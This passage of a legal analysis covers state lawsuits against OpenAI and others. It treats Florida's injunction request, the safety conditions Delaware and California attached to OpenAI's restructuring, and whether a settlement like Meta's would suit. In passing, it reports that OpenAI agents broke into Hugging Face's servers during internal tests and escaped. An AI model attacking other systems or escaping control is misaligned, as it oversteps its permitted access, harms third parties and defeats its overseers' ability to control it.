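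The two plaintiffs, Anthropic and Florida, also had different reasons to hurry. Anthropic was losing customers and asked the San Francisco court for emergency relief when it filed its complaint. OpenAI can keep running ChatGPT while Florida's case continues, so delay does it little harm. By 5 December Florida's case was 187 days old, older than Anthropic's had been when Lin gave final judgment, and no ruling had been reported on whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

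Florida tried to change this in September, when it asked for the temporary injunction on new models and on minors' use of ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) covered the request, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Florida's courts often presume irreparable harm when the state is enforcing its own laws, which gives Florida an advantage that Anthropic lacked. But OpenAI can ask why Florida waited almost four months if the danger was so serious, much as a federal judge in Minnesota held a three-month delay against xAI. Florida has a fair answer for most of that time, because its case was in the wrong court until September and the attack on Hugging Face happened only after it had sued.

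Meta's experience suggests how long the rest could take. Dozens of attorneys general sued it in October 2023. It took about a year to get a ruling that most of the claims could go ahead, and nearly three years to reach a settlement.

### Endings without a judgment

The legislature can change the law, as Colorado did. This suits a company that mainly wants to avoid a duty, but it leaves the constitutional arguments unresolved when another state passes a similar statute.

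A dispute can also end when the company changes its conduct. X stopped training on third parties' data after talks with Ireland's regulator, and no court had to rule. When a state seeks penalties, a change of conduct doesn't end the case, because penalties are for past violations. It affects only the request for an injunction, which governs future conduct, and the company must still show that it won't start again. OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models therefore gives it an argument against an injunction in Florida or California, but hardly any against a fine.

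Most often the parties settle. The families who sued Character Technologies settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on whether a chatbot's output is speech. In September 2024, Texas reached an early settlement over claims made about generative AI with Pieces Technologies, a small company that sold hospitals summaries of patients' records. Texas said Pieces had understated how often its product made things up. The company denied this, paid no penalty, and agreed to explain its accuracy figures and warn customers about harmful uses. Those duties are much narrower than what Texas now wants from OpenAI.

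### The terms on which OpenAI restructured

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California reached a safety agreement with OpenAI, the most detailed so far between an American state and a frontier developer. Neither had sued. OpenAI agreed because it needed them not to object to a change in its corporate structure.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary. A charity's assets are legally tied to its purpose, so its directors cannot simply hand them to investors. Members of the public generally lack standing to sue to enforce that purpose, so attorneys general do it for them. Delaware had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California because the charity operates and holds assets there. Either state could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. That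 was a serious threat because SoftBank had made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on the restructuring.

OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's control and dropped that plan in May 2025. Under the final arrangement, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the main safety conditions:

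- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings, and within a year at least one more Foundation director had to be off that board as well.
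- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

California's agreement also has OpenAI continue its efforts to reduce risks to teenagers and keeps the company in the state.

The rule about what directors may consider is unusual, because the directors of an ordinary company are expected to protect its shareholders. It is also hard to enforce, because a board that releases a risky model can say that the release serves humanity, and few outsiders could prove that the directors were thinking about revenue. The power to stop a release is more concrete, but it is held mostly by the same people who run the company, since the two boards overlapped almost completely when the deal closed. That power might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests, although the committee is also supposed to oversee model development.

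The conditions on OpenAI are also hard to enforce. Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and California signed a memorandum of understanding. Neither is a court judgment, so OpenAI would not be in contempt of court if it broke a condition. An attorney general would have to start a new case, either over the broken agreement or under charity law, which can allow a court to remove directors or recover misused assets. A judge would probably reserve those remedies for a severe breach, so they may not be a credible threat over a missed safety review.

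Some Californians want Bonta to reopen the deal. In May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman, a coalition of more than 50 labour, charitable and civic groups wrote to him about evidence from the case. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the groups said the trial showed that OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure partly by how much they would gain from it. They also said text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives gave reason to doubt the board's independence. The coalition values the nonprofit's assets at $180 billion or more. It asked for an independent valuation before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and for a review of whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments.

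The second request, to check whether OpenAI has kept its promises, is more realistic. Investors have put in money based on the new structure, so a court would be very reluctant to undo it unless OpenAI had misled the attorneys general about something important. The coalition suggests that it did, but its evidence is mostly about money and independence. Checking the promises doesn't require a finding that OpenAI misled anyone, and the safety promises became much more relevant two months later, when the agents got out.

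### The Meta settlement as a model

The states suing OpenAI have a more recent example in Meta's August 2026 settlement over teenagers and social media. Bernard and Hendrix call it a landmark that may have "whetted the appetite" of attorneys general. The claims against the two companies about young people's safety and data are similar.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports that this consumer-protection approach has won $942 million from Meta, a total that may include more than the August settlement. That is roughly two days of Meta's 2024 revenue, which was about $164 billion. For a company of that size, the duties a settlement imposes are likely to matter more than the payment.

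OpenAI has reasons to want something similar. One agreement could replace ten or more trials and give the company a single set of rules for teenagers' accounts. It already has parental controls and a teenage version of ChatGPT, so it could probably accept duties about age checks and parental consent without rebuilding its product. It has also said it wants rules for the whole industry. Judging by the title of an analysis that Bernard and Hendrix cite, part of the Meta settlement seems to depend on what rival companies do. OpenAI would surely ask for a similar term.

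But the states are in a weaker position against OpenAI than they were against Meta. Far more attorneys general sued Meta, and by 2026 they had spent years collecting its documents. The suits against OpenAI have barely started, and the company may prefer to see whether a judge dismisses some of the claims before it offers much to settle.

Meta's settlement is also a model for only part of the dispute. Meta's case involved nothing like an agent breaking into another company's servers, so the settlement is of little use for California's nuisance claim or Iowa's count on testing. The parties could settle the claims about children first and keep litigating the claims about testing.

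### What settlement gains and loses

The obvious gain is speed. Meta's case took almost three years even with a settlement, and a trial and appeals would have added more time. By the time a court rules against a chatbot in 2030, that chatbot will have been off the market for years.

A settlement can also be much more specific than a judgment. A judge who finds that OpenAI deceived parents can forbid the deception, but would struggle to justify rules for age checks or the supervision of agents. The parties can agree to such rules because neither has to prove that a statute requires them. If a court enters the agreement as an order, a breach is contempt, so the agreement is much stronger than the promises OpenAI gave Delaware and California.

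Even a strong order may not change a company much. Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission over privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. Supporters can argue that the 2012 order made the large penalty possible, while critics can object that it took seven years and a scandal for anyone to act on it.

The main drawback of a settlement is that it sets no precedent. If the states settle, no appeals court will decide whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's advice or whether each user counts as a separate violation, and the next state and developer will have to argue both questions again. This particularly hurts smaller developers, which can't afford to litigate these questions and had no say in the terms between OpenAI and the states that would become the industry's standard. But a precedent can also hurt the plaintiff, so a state that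 fears a broad free-speech ruling for OpenAI may serve its residents better by settling.

A settlement may also keep evidence from the public. A trial would show what OpenAI's employees knew about GPT-4o or the escaped agents, while a settlement usually lets a company pay without admitting anything and keep most of its documents private. The states can insist on disclosure, as Minnesota did when it settled with the tobacco companies in 1998. It made them open tens of millions of pages of internal documents to the public, and researchers still use them.
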